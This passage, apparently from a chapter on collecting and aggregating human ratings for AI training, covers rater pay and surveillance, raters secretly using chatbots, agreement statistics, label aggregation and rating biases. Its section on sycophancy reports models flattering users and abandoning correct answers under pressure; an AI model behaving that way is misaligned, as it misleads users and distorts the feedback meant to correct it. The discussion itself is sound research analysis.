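Bonuses for quality help when extra effort can improve the result. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses improved work on some tasks and not others, and that they had to be large enough for workers to notice. For example, a proofreader can find more errors by rereading a page, but a bonus won't help someone who doesn't know the safe dose of a drug and can't look it up.

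In November 2025, Mercor ended the Instagram project and invited its thousands of workers to a new one, which they told Dzieza was the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. If Mason and Watts' result holds for such work, the pay cut should have reduced the amount of tagging but not its quality. But Mercor also removed the support channels and team leaders, so even someone with the company's records could not separate the effect of lower pay from the effect of the resulting confusion.

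Hourly pay removes the penalty for care and gives workers a reason to be slow. Suppliers respond with time limits and monitoring.

### Time limits and surveillance

Short time limits suit some tasks. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna and colleagues had people do simple labelling so fast that they were certain to make mistakes. The researchers varied the order of the items and used response times to work out which answers were probably right. For tasks such as checking images, this was often about ten times as fast as the usual majority vote. The method worked because the errors were mostly random slips of timing. It cannot correct systematic errors, such as a criterion that a hurried lawyer leaves out of a rubric.

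Workers on professional platforms say that their time limits keep shrinking. A retail expert told Dzieza that her target for one task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Nearly all the Mercor workers he spoke with said that demands rose as projects continued, while time and pay fell. Dzieza's industry sources say this happens when an AI company tests the first batch of, say, chemistry data and then changes its request. The new tasks take longer than the supplier had allowed for in its price, so the supplier cuts pay or hurries the workers.

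Mercor tracked its contractors' computer activity with software called Insightful, which could mark time as unproductive. Mercor could then deduct that time from their pay. The company says it needs such tracking to bill accurately and to prevent cheating. The television producer said he switched the tracker off while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target. If many people do this, the recorded times are too short, and a manager who trusts them will conclude that the target was reasonable. The tracker's screenshots are also a security risk, as a breach at Mercor in 2026 showed.

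Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of them under false names because they feared retaliation. The woman whose hours collapsed told Bianet that an unnamed supplier had similarly cut the time allowed per task, did not pay for overruns, and had tripled the number of workers. The pattern is credible because several people on different projects report it, but their testimony doesn't establish how common it is, since people with a grievance are more willing to talk to a reporter. Mercor's spokesperson replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

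The accounts also do not measure how time limits affected the quality of the data. Neither Dzieza nor Bianet compares rubrics written in three and a half hours with rubrics written in eight, though the faster ones are plausibly worse. Suppliers could easily make this comparison by giving experts the same tasks under randomly chosen time limits and having reviewers who do not know the limits grade the results. A buyer of ratings can ask for that comparison before agreeing to a deadline.

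### Feedback to raters

Unlike a failed test, feedback tells a rater what to change. Dow and colleagues tested feedback in 2012 by asking crowd workers to write reviews of six products they owned. Some workers got no feedback, some assessed their own work against a checklist, and some received comments from an expert. Self-assessment and expert comments both led to better reviews, and workers who received expert comments revised their work more. Self-assessment is an obvious place to start because it costs almost nothing.

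Platforms often dismiss raters without explaining why. Workers on Surge AI's platform told Dzieza that they often learned of their dismissal when they logged in and found no tasks. One could not tell whether he had been dismissed for working too much or too badly. Unexplained dismissals may remove poor raters, but the others learn nothing from them about quality and may copy whatever they think helped other raters stay.

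### What people do when they know they are training an AI

The choices described so far affect how carefully raters work. Raters may also answer differently simply because they know that a model will learn from their answers.

Three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money will accept $2 out of $10, but many people refuse because the split is unfair.

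*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which participants received offers to split money from other people or from an AI. Each experiment had roughly 200–300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according to the university's press release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants were told that their answers would train an AI to make proposals, and others were told nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI held out for fair splits more often, even though it cost them money.

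Participants changed their behaviour whether or not teaching the AI to be fair could get them better offers from it later, so self-interest alone does not explain the change. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers with two experiments, had already found that people would give up reward to teach fairness to an AI they would never meet.

Treiman and colleagues then invited the participants back and told them that this time their answers would not train anything. People who had trained the AI before kept playing as they had the first time. The researchers interpret this as a habit, but it might also be a wish to be consistent or a lasting change in what the players thought was fair.

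The motive is uncertain too. The researchers had not asked participants why they made their choices, and Kool pointed out in WashU's press release that the setting may only have strengthened an ordinary dislike of unfair offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to distinguish quick reactions from calculated ones. In three further experiments, some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, either their own or other people's. A participant planning ahead to earn more money should accept every low offer, because this earns money now and teaches the AI to accept the participant's own low offers later. Participants rejected the unfair offers instead. The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition when they train AI.

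That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because a person could make the same choice after thinking hard and deciding that fairness is worth more than a dollar. Limiting how long people had to decide, or giving them a distracting second task, would test the speed of the decision more directly.

Professional rating differs from this game in several ways. A doctor who compares two answers about a swollen leg gives up no money by choosing the better one and has no bargaining partner to punish. The doctor also knows from the start that the ratings will train a model, so there are no ratings made without that knowledge to compare them with. The game shows that telling people their choices will train an AI can change those choices, at least where fairness is involved, but it does not show that such a doctor would misjudge a dose.

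Data from people who know they are training an AI will mislead a developer who wants to predict which offers people accept in real life. The same data may still be better than people's everyday choices for learning how they think an AI ought to behave. A developer can check whether knowing about the training changes its raters' answers by telling a random half that their answers will train a model and the other half, truthfully, that theirs will only go into a report. People who have already done training work are a poor choice for the second group, because the change in behaviour persisted.

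### Raters who use AI to do the rating

When a rater pastes the task into a chatbot, the developer pays for a human judgement and gets a model's. The model's judgement can be useful, as the use of AI judges shows, but the developer does not know which ratings came from a model, or which model it was, and will treat agreement between two ratings from the same chatbot as agreement between two people.

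In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West made the first well-known measurement of how often crowd workers use language models. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, then used the workers' keystrokes and a detector trained on this task to estimate that 33–46% of the summaries came from a language model. In a larger follow-up, the estimate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and disabling copy and paste cut model use by about half, but the summaries from workers who were asked not to use a model also contained less of the essential information.

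Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported in 2025 that 34% of the participants they surveyed on a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The figure depends on the participants' honesty and is a share of people, not of answers. In the same year, Westwood built an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. His experiment shows that people could cheat this way, but it doesn't show how many do.

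Professionals are also tempted to use AI for this work, and sometimes have more at stake. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, according to Mint, which does not say how many. The retail expert whose time limit shrank told Dzieza that she turned off the tracking software and asked two chatbots to come up with a request they could not answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded artificial and, if so, to make it sound more human. Her account suggests that tight deadlines encourage the cheating that surveillance is meant to prevent, although a single case cannot show how often this happens.

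Each method of detecting raters' chatbot use misses some cases. Text detectors can't check ratings that consist only of clicking an option. Tracking software records one computer, so it misses a chatbot used on a phone. Disabling copy and paste does not stop raters from retyping text. Hidden test items work least well on tasks that models do well, because a rater who consults a good chatbot will get the known answers right.

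Detectors also flag honest raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use a chatbot, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It will flag 80 cheats and 45 honest raters, so more than a third of the flags are false. Dagens PS repeats Fast Company's report of a worker who was accused of cheating, denied it, lost the account and said that $3,000 of work went unpaid. It is therefore better to respond to a flag by talking to the rater, or by asking for the judgement again in a live call with the screen shared, than by dismissing them.

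## Measuring agreement and combining judgements

Developers usually send at least some items to two or more raters, which lets them measure how far the raters agree. They then have several answers for each of those items to combine into one. But raters can agree by luck or because they share a mistake, and they can disagree when each has a good reason.

### How far raters agree

Raw agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot outputs as safe or unsafe. Both say "safe" on 85 and "unsafe" on 5. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater calls 5 of those unsafe that the other calls safe. Their raw agreement is 90%.

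Luck could account for much of that. Each rater says "safe" 90 times in 100. Two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would both say "safe" on 81% of outputs (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unsafe" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that the real raters achieved:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

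Our two raters fall short of that standard, but kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If they had both said "safe" on 45 outputs, both said "unsafe" on 45, and still split on the other 10, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Safety data often look more like our original example, because most outputs are harmless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures.

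Kappa can also be similar in quite different situations. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Chance would give 50%, so their kappa is 0.45, almost the same as for our safety raters. A safety team would learn more from a simple count. Of the 15 outputs that at least one of our raters flagged, both flagged only 5, so most of their agreement is about which outputs are safe.

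Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings would differ. Our raters produced 180 "safe" labels and 20 "unsafe" ones, so two random draws would differ 18.1% of the time. The raters actually differed on 10% of outputs, so alpha is 1 − 10/18.1, or 0.447. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also count small disagreements less than large ones. On a five-point scale with squared distances, a 5 against a 4 counts as 1, and a 5 against a 1 counts as 16.

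Alpha and kappa are nearly equal in our example, but they can differ widely when the two raters have different rating habits. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and the other gives every answer a 2, kappa is 0, while alpha is close to −1 because it counts the constant gap as disagreement. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) nevertheless describes the two measures as mathematically equivalent for two raters who sort every item into categories.

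| Measure | When it applies | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Always, beside a corrected figure | High whenever one label dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories, no missing ratings | Low when one label dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, an ordered scale | The developer chooses how much a near miss counts |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more ratings per item, unordered categories | Low when one label dominates |
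| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale, missing ratings allowed | A constant gap between raters lowers it |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Low when the items hardly differ in quality |

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine answers is to take the most common one. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, because all three are right on 34% of items and exactly two on another 44%. On items where a shared bias leaves each rater right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time.

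Agreement statistics can't distinguish items that raters usually get right from items they usually get wrong. On a two-way choice, two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of items, because both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%. Two independent raters who are each right 30% of the time also agree on 58%.

Enlarging the panel also stops helping beyond a point. If one item in ten triggers the bias, a single rater is right 66% of the time overall and a panel of three is right 73% of the time. With hundreds of raters, accuracy levels off at about 90%. Whether or not an item triggers the bias, about 70% of the votes then go to the majority answer, so the panel's wrong answers have as much support as its right ones.

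### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote counts a careful expert and a distracted beginner equally. If the developer knows how often each rater is right, it can weight each vote by the log-odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5, or 0.41, and one who does no better than a coin toss gets zero. If two raters at 60% disagree with one at 90%, the better rater outweighs their combined 0.81 and, if both answers were equally likely beforehand, has an 80% probability of being right. It would take six raters at 60% to outvote the better rater.

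*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1981 that a suitably weighted majority is the best possible rule. The weights above also assume that raters err independently. If the two raters at 60% had copied each other, their combined weight should be that of a single rater.

Developers rarely know how accurate their raters are, since that would require knowing the right answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating rater accuracy without those answers. It estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, and then repeats both steps with the improved estimates.

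Suppose three raters, A, B and C, label 100 outputs. The method can start from a majority vote, which marks 40 outputs as unsafe and 60 as safe, and then compare each rater with those provisional labels. Suppose C flagged 20 of the 40 unsafe outputs and 3 of the 60 safe ones. C is then ten times as likely to label an output "unsafe" if it is unsafe than if it is safe (50% against 5%). A "safe" label from C is much weaker evidence, because C is only 1.9 times as likely to give it to a safe output as to an unsafe one (95% against 50%). Suppose also that A and B are right 70% of the time on both kinds of output.

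The next step re-estimates each label. On one output, C said "unsafe" while A and B said "safe". The starting odds of "unsafe" are 40 to 60. C's answer multiplies them by 10, and A's and B's answers each multiply them by 3/7. The result is about 1.22 to 1, or a 55% probability that the output is unsafe, so C's answer outweighs the other two. The method then recalculates everyone's error rates, counting this output as 55% unsafe and 45% safe. This slightly raises the estimated error rates for A and B and slightly lowers them for C. The method repeats the two steps until the figures stop changing.

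*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes the result as an approximation to the weighting a developer would use if they could count each rater's errors against true answers. A serious weakness is that if A and B share a bias, their agreement makes both look reliable, and the method gives less weight to C, who may be the only correct rater.

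Known answers are the obvious protection. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how well models recognise sights and sounds in video, combined raters' answers with Dawid and Skene's method. It fixed the labels of a trusted subset that five people had annotated, and used each rater's errors on that subset as the starting estimate of that rater's reliability. It also gave its in-house experts high reliability from the start, which was the researchers' assumption and did not come from the data.

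Later methods add other explanations for a wrong answer. GLAD, which dates from 2009, assumes that a rater's chance of being right depends on the rater's ability multiplied by how easy the item is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 1 is right 90% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2.2, but only 55% of the time when easiness is 0.2. Modelling easiness separately from ability keeps a rater who drew many hard items from looking incompetent. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes MACE, a 2013 model used to look for spammers by treating each answer as either competent or noise.

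Researchers disagree about when to use a more complex method than majority vote. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method when raters make different kinds of error. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority vote did better with 10–20 fairly good raters, because the complex methods fitted noise. These positions are compatible, since estimating error rates takes many answers from each rater, and raters who are about equally good should get about equal weights anyway. A developer can find out which method works better on its own data by withholding some known answers from both and comparing their results with those answers.

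### Asking raters how sure they are

Weighting a rater by their track record gives all their answers the same weight, but people are surer of some answers than others. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested whether pairs can use their sense of how sure they are. Two people each saw two very brief displays of six striped patches and separately judged which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer.

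In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar ability detected contrast better together than their better members did alone. The gain disappeared in a version where partners saw only each other's choices. It returned in a version where partners could talk, even though they never learned the right answers.

The results fitted a model in which partners communicate only how confident they are:

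pair's sensitivity = (sensitivity of one + sensitivity of the other) / √2

Sensitivity measures how well a person detects small differences in contrast. Two equally sensitive partners should do 41% better together than either does alone. If one partner is only a fifth as sensitive as the other, the pair should do 15% worse than the better partner, because the weaker partner's confidence gets more influence than their sensitivity justifies. The pair should match the better partner when the weaker one is about 0.4 times as sensitive. Bahrami and colleagues tested this by secretly adding visual noise to one partner's display, and most pairs below that ratio did worse than their better member. A specialist and a beginner who settle a disputed rating by comparing confidence may run into the same problem, although the study tested only judgements of contrast.

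Raters may be able to combine their judgements without talking. *Does interaction matter?* describes an earlier finding that always taking the more confident of two people's answers can beat either person alone. But experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat found that this rule makes the combined answer worse on misleading items, where the majority is confidently wrong. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes how partners' confidence ratings drift towards each other over repeated trials, so raters should record their confidence before they hear anyone else's.

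*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test that is closer to the work of judging AI. People read a debate between two AI models about an unfamiliar scientific topic, then chose one of two statements. After the debate, individual answers were right 61.3% of the time, groups' majority votes 62.5%, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%, so majority voting added little. Confidence was more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of answers were that confident.

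### Letting raters talk

Some of Carro and colleagues' participants also discussed their answers for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The accuracy of three copies of one AI model fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the researchers required them to reach a consensus.

A much larger experiment found a big benefit. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Each person first had 20 seconds per question to write down an estimate alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

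The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. A second chance to think does not explain the difference, because people's new answers to questions they had not discussed improved by less than 3%. A laboratory experiment with 100 students replicated the result, and the students said that their groups had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

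Independence still mattered, but more between groups than between people. Discussion made estimates more similar within each group and more different between groups. Averaging revised estimates from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging those from people who had talked to each other. The average of five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. But one or two group answers were no more accurate than the 5 or 10 separate first estimates of their members.

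The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. When groups' numerical answers are averaged, errors in opposite directions cancel, but a group's answer to a two-way choice can only be right or wrong. Navajas and colleagues also limit their claim to general-knowledge questions where people can easily judge whether an answer is plausible and nobody gains by voting dishonestly. Members of a group can check a guess about a tower against buildings they know, but they may have nothing to compare an unfamiliar scientific claim with. The main analysis covers only the 280 groups with complete answer sheets, out of as many as 946, and these groups may have been more attentive than the rest.

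Developers who want to try discussion should split raters into several small groups that don't communicate with each other, and keep the answers raters gave before the discussion. Without those earlier answers, a rater whom the others persuaded looks the same in the data as one who agreed from the start.

### When disagreement is information

All of these methods assume there is a right answer to recover. It can be hard to tell whether one exists, as it was when three psychiatrists scored chatbot responses for Jafari and colleagues.

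The researchers wrote mental-health messages at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. The psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes. Each then worked alone, scoring all 360 responses on eight qualities without knowing which model had written each one, giving 8,640 scores. Across all eight qualities, the intraclass correlation was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses.

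The psychiatrists agreed most on active listening (0.30) and least on boundaries (0.09), meaning how clearly a response explains an AI's limits and recommends professional help. Alpha for boundaries was −0.20. A constant gap between raters produces a negative alpha, and it fits the scores better than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored high, others scored low. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, regardless of how the others scored them.

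In the interviews, C said that a response had to remind users they were talking to an AI and not a professional to get a high score. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The researchers see this as a conflict of values that further training could not remove, and they warn that a longer joint session might produce conformity instead of independent judgement.

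The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement. It reserves a 4 for a response that states its role clearly and recommends care where needed, but has no obvious score for one that recommends care without stating its role. A developer could instead ask two yes-or-no questions: does the response state that it comes from an AI, and does it recommend professional help? The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the developer could ask them that one policy question directly instead of having to reconcile 360 conflicting scores.

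Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the most potential for harm, because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm. In the rubric they print, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed it, C considered the responses safer than the other two psychiatrists did, but less adequate as support. The abstract names suicide and self-harm as the subjects of greatest disagreement, but disagreement was marginally higher for responses that reinforced hallucinations. The average distance of a score from the three psychiatrists' mean was 0.60 points for hallucinations and for suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. These differences are small on a five-point scale.

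The study's design makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement was principled. No psychiatrist scored the same response twice, so we cannot tell how often they would have contradicted themselves. Also, if the four models' responses were similar in quality, the intraclass correlation would be low even for careful raters, because there would be little difference to detect.

Even so, the psychiatrists' consistent differences and the reasons they gave are good evidence that they applied different standards. Developers can look for the same signs in their own data. If raters disagree because of random error, they will sometimes contradict their own earlier answers. If they disagree because some of them lack knowledge, they will agree once somebody points out the relevant fact, such as the maximum dose of a drug. If they have different standards, each rater will answer consistently, and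 they will still disagree after learning the relevant facts and be able to explain why.

Differences between populations are another sign that disagreement isn't just random error, which would not follow demographic lines. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings for conversational AI, whose builders found that raters disagreed substantially and that their demographic characteristics predicted the disagreement. Suppose 80% of a panel belongs to one group, of whom 20% find a joke offensive, and 20% belongs to another, of whom 70% do. Overall, 30% find it offensive, so a majority vote would label the joke inoffensive even though most of the second group objects. Reporting the 30% figure wouldn't show the difference between the groups either. To see it, the developer has to record who gave which answer and recruit enough people from each group to compare them.

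Replacing the public with experts doesn't remove such differences. According to Jafari and colleagues, Gordon and others found that experts often add disagreements that come from their professional perspectives.

### One label or the whole distribution

The case for a single label is strongest when the question has a factual answer. If four pharmacists call a dose safe and a fifth calls it unsafe after misreading the decimal point, recording "80% safe" treats a mistake as a difference of opinion. Systems also have to act, and a filter must either block a message or let it through.

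Measuring a distribution of judgements also takes many ratings per item. If 60% of a population finds something offensive, the share in a random sample of five people will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. With 100 people, the typical error is about 5 points. Most projects have only a few ratings per item, and a two-to-one split among them is weak evidence of how the population divides.

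A majority label makes a 51–49 split look the same as a unanimous vote. An average can also hide the most important answer. Suppose three psychiatrists score the severity of potential harm in a response as 5, 5 and 1, where 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The mean is 3.7 and the median is 5. A developer that uses the median will treat the response as harmless, while one that uses the lowest score will block it. Jafari and colleagues are right to call this a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes the system makes and whom they harm.

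They argue that larger panels would not solve the problem, but that depends on what the developer wants. Averaging three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall intraclass correlation from 0.27 to 0.53. By the same formula, averaging ten would give about 0.79, which counts as excellent, provided the other seven resembled the first three. Another ten such psychiatrists would then produce nearly the same averages, but those averages might still describe a standard of care that none of the twenty would defend.

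The researchers recommend measuring agreement separately for each quality and pooling scores only where agreement is adequate. For the other qualities, raters would state their clinical approach before they start, so that the developer can see which approach produced which scores. If raters disagreed strongly about a response, the system would behave more cautiously or a person would review it. For a crisis line, the developer could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits callers in danger. The developer of a general chatbot can't easily do this, because they don't know whether the next user is in crisis or merely curious.

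The choice between a single label and the distribution of ratings also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. Storing every rating with the rater's identity, confidence and reason costs little compared with collecting the ratings. A developer can combine those records into a single label at any time and change the rule for combining them later, but can't recover a minority's view if it kept only the label.

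## Finding and reducing bias in ratings

Pooling ratings does not remove the errors that raters share. These errors often come from details of the task, such as which answer the rater reads first. Such details affect ratings because people often have no opinion of an answer until someone asks for one.

### Preferences that form while people answer

In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people construct many of their preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. Experiments had shown, for instance, that people may choose A over B and yet give B the higher score when rating them on a scale. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

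Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such instability in two public sets of AI ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 out of 100 once and 54 another time. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which of these the rater thought of first. Another rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange of greetings, which contains almost nothing to have an opinion about.

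The researchers classified 44 such repeats and attributed 25 of them to the rater having no real opinion. They had selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the count does not show how common the problem is. PluriHarms gives a better idea of that. It had a hundred people rate how harmful various requests were, and three pairs of requests asked for much the same thing in different words. One person's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 cases, and by more than 30 points in 17%. This suggests that most judgements stay about the same when a request is reworded but a substantial minority change, though the result rests on only three pairs.

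The less consistent raters also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Part of this link may come from the scale, since someone who gives nearly every request a 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters can therefore also remove lenient ones. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer should check whether filtering has removed lenient raters before treating the filtered data as cleaner.

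### Order and position

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recalls a 1977 experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Order may also influence raters comparing two chatbot answers, because the first sets the standard for judging the second or because the second is fresher in their memory.

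To expose a position effect, a developer shows the same pair in both orders to different raters. Suppose raters choose answer A 60% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second:

preference for A = (60% + 50%) / 2 = 55%

position effect = 60% − 50% = 10 points

If A had always come first, the developer would have recorded a 60% preference and could not have known that half the lead came from A's position. It takes about 190 ratings in each order to distinguish a 10-point gap clearly from chance. Developers rarely collect that many for one pair, so they pool ratings from many pairs, randomise the order and count how often raters choose the answer shown first. Without a position effect, raters should choose it close to 50% of the time.

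Recent data show little overall position bias among human raters. In the ratings that *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found no significant position preference among its human raters. Raters who favour opposite positions can still produce an even total, so the developer should also count each rater's choices separately.

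AI judges show more position bias than people, and they differ in which position they favour, so a correction that works for one judge may make another worse. On the same data where people chose the two positions equally often, all three AI judges favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges favoured the first answer. They chose the first position in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in both orders in 4.2%, so swapping the answers reversed the verdict in nearly a fifth of comparisons.

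### Length

A longer answer can cover more, and a rater in a hurry can see its length without checking its content. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality by varying how thorough, precise and nuanced they told it to be. In direct comparisons, 51 practising lawyers chose the output meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

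The better outputs were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer. Returning lawyers then judged 300 matched comparisons. As in the position check, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, about 66% of the margin by which the lawyers beat chance at picking the better output was associated with length.

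If that share applied to all the comparisons, about 11 of the 17 points above chance would be associated with length and 6 with everything else. When the better output was shorter, the lawyers would then choose it only about 45% of the time. Yang and colleagues warn against calling the whole association with length bias, because a legal memo that deals with more exceptions is longer for a good reason. To tell the difference, a developer could pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and see whether its ratings rise.

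Raters do not always prefer longer answers. The raters in *Cheems* preferred longer answers when the difference in length was moderate and shorter ones when it was very large. In the preference data studied in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and length alone could not predict the choice. The lawyers' result may therefore be specific to long professional documents, where thoroughness matters and checking is slow.

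### Confident tone

Raters who cannot check a claim may judge it by how sure it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in 2023 that assertive wording distorted raters' judgements of how many factual errors an answer contained. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias" among the common errors in preference data and gives the example of raters preferring a fluent wrong answer.

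To test whether an assertive tone hides mistakes from raters, a developer can write two versions of one answer, one assertive and one hedged, with the same facts and the same mistakes. Different raters then mark the errors in each version. If they find four mistakes in the hedged version and only two in the assertive one, the assertive tone has hidden half the mistakes. Hedges add words, so the developer must keep the two versions the same length. The developer should also include some answers where the confidence is justified, because penalising all confident writing is also a bias.

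### Agreement with the user or the rater

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters in existing human preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Later experiments have measured how people rate agreeable answers, including answers from systems they were using themselves.

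Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and with instructions to be "objective" (putting accuracy ahead of agreement), mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 81.9% with the objective instructions, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic instructions.

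In one study, 200 people used a randomly chosen version to discuss contested policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. In another, 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default. An AI grader rated the final emails as similar in quality whichever version people had used, so the lower satisfaction with the objective version did not come from visibly worse results.

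People did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the default. The default already sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so extra flattery may have made little difference. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), however, found that participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's in two experiments, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones.

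Too much flattery can also lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read responses to personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Their ratings rose from the critical responses to the neutral or affirming ones, then fell for the openly sycophantic ones. These studies are consistent if people dislike both contradiction and flattery they can recognise. In that case, the risk is that training produces a moderate agreeableness that nobody complains about, although OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users so heavily.

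Some of these participants had talked to the system themselves and were judging its responses to them. A paid rater who reads someone else's conversation has less pride at stake but may still favour the answer that matches the user's view or the rater's own. A developer can measure the effect of the user's view by reversing it while keeping both answers the same. Suppose 65% of raters prefer an answer supporting a four-day week when the user favours one, and 45% prefer it when the user opposes one. The user's view has moved the ratings by 20 percentage points. The developer can measure the effect of raters' own views by asking for them in a separate session and comparing them with the ratings.

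### Anchoring and fatigue

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information one receives. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees asthma in a patient's file and discounts later signs of heart failure. For a rater, the anchor may be a colleague's score, a label filled in by a model, or an unusually bad answer just before the current one.

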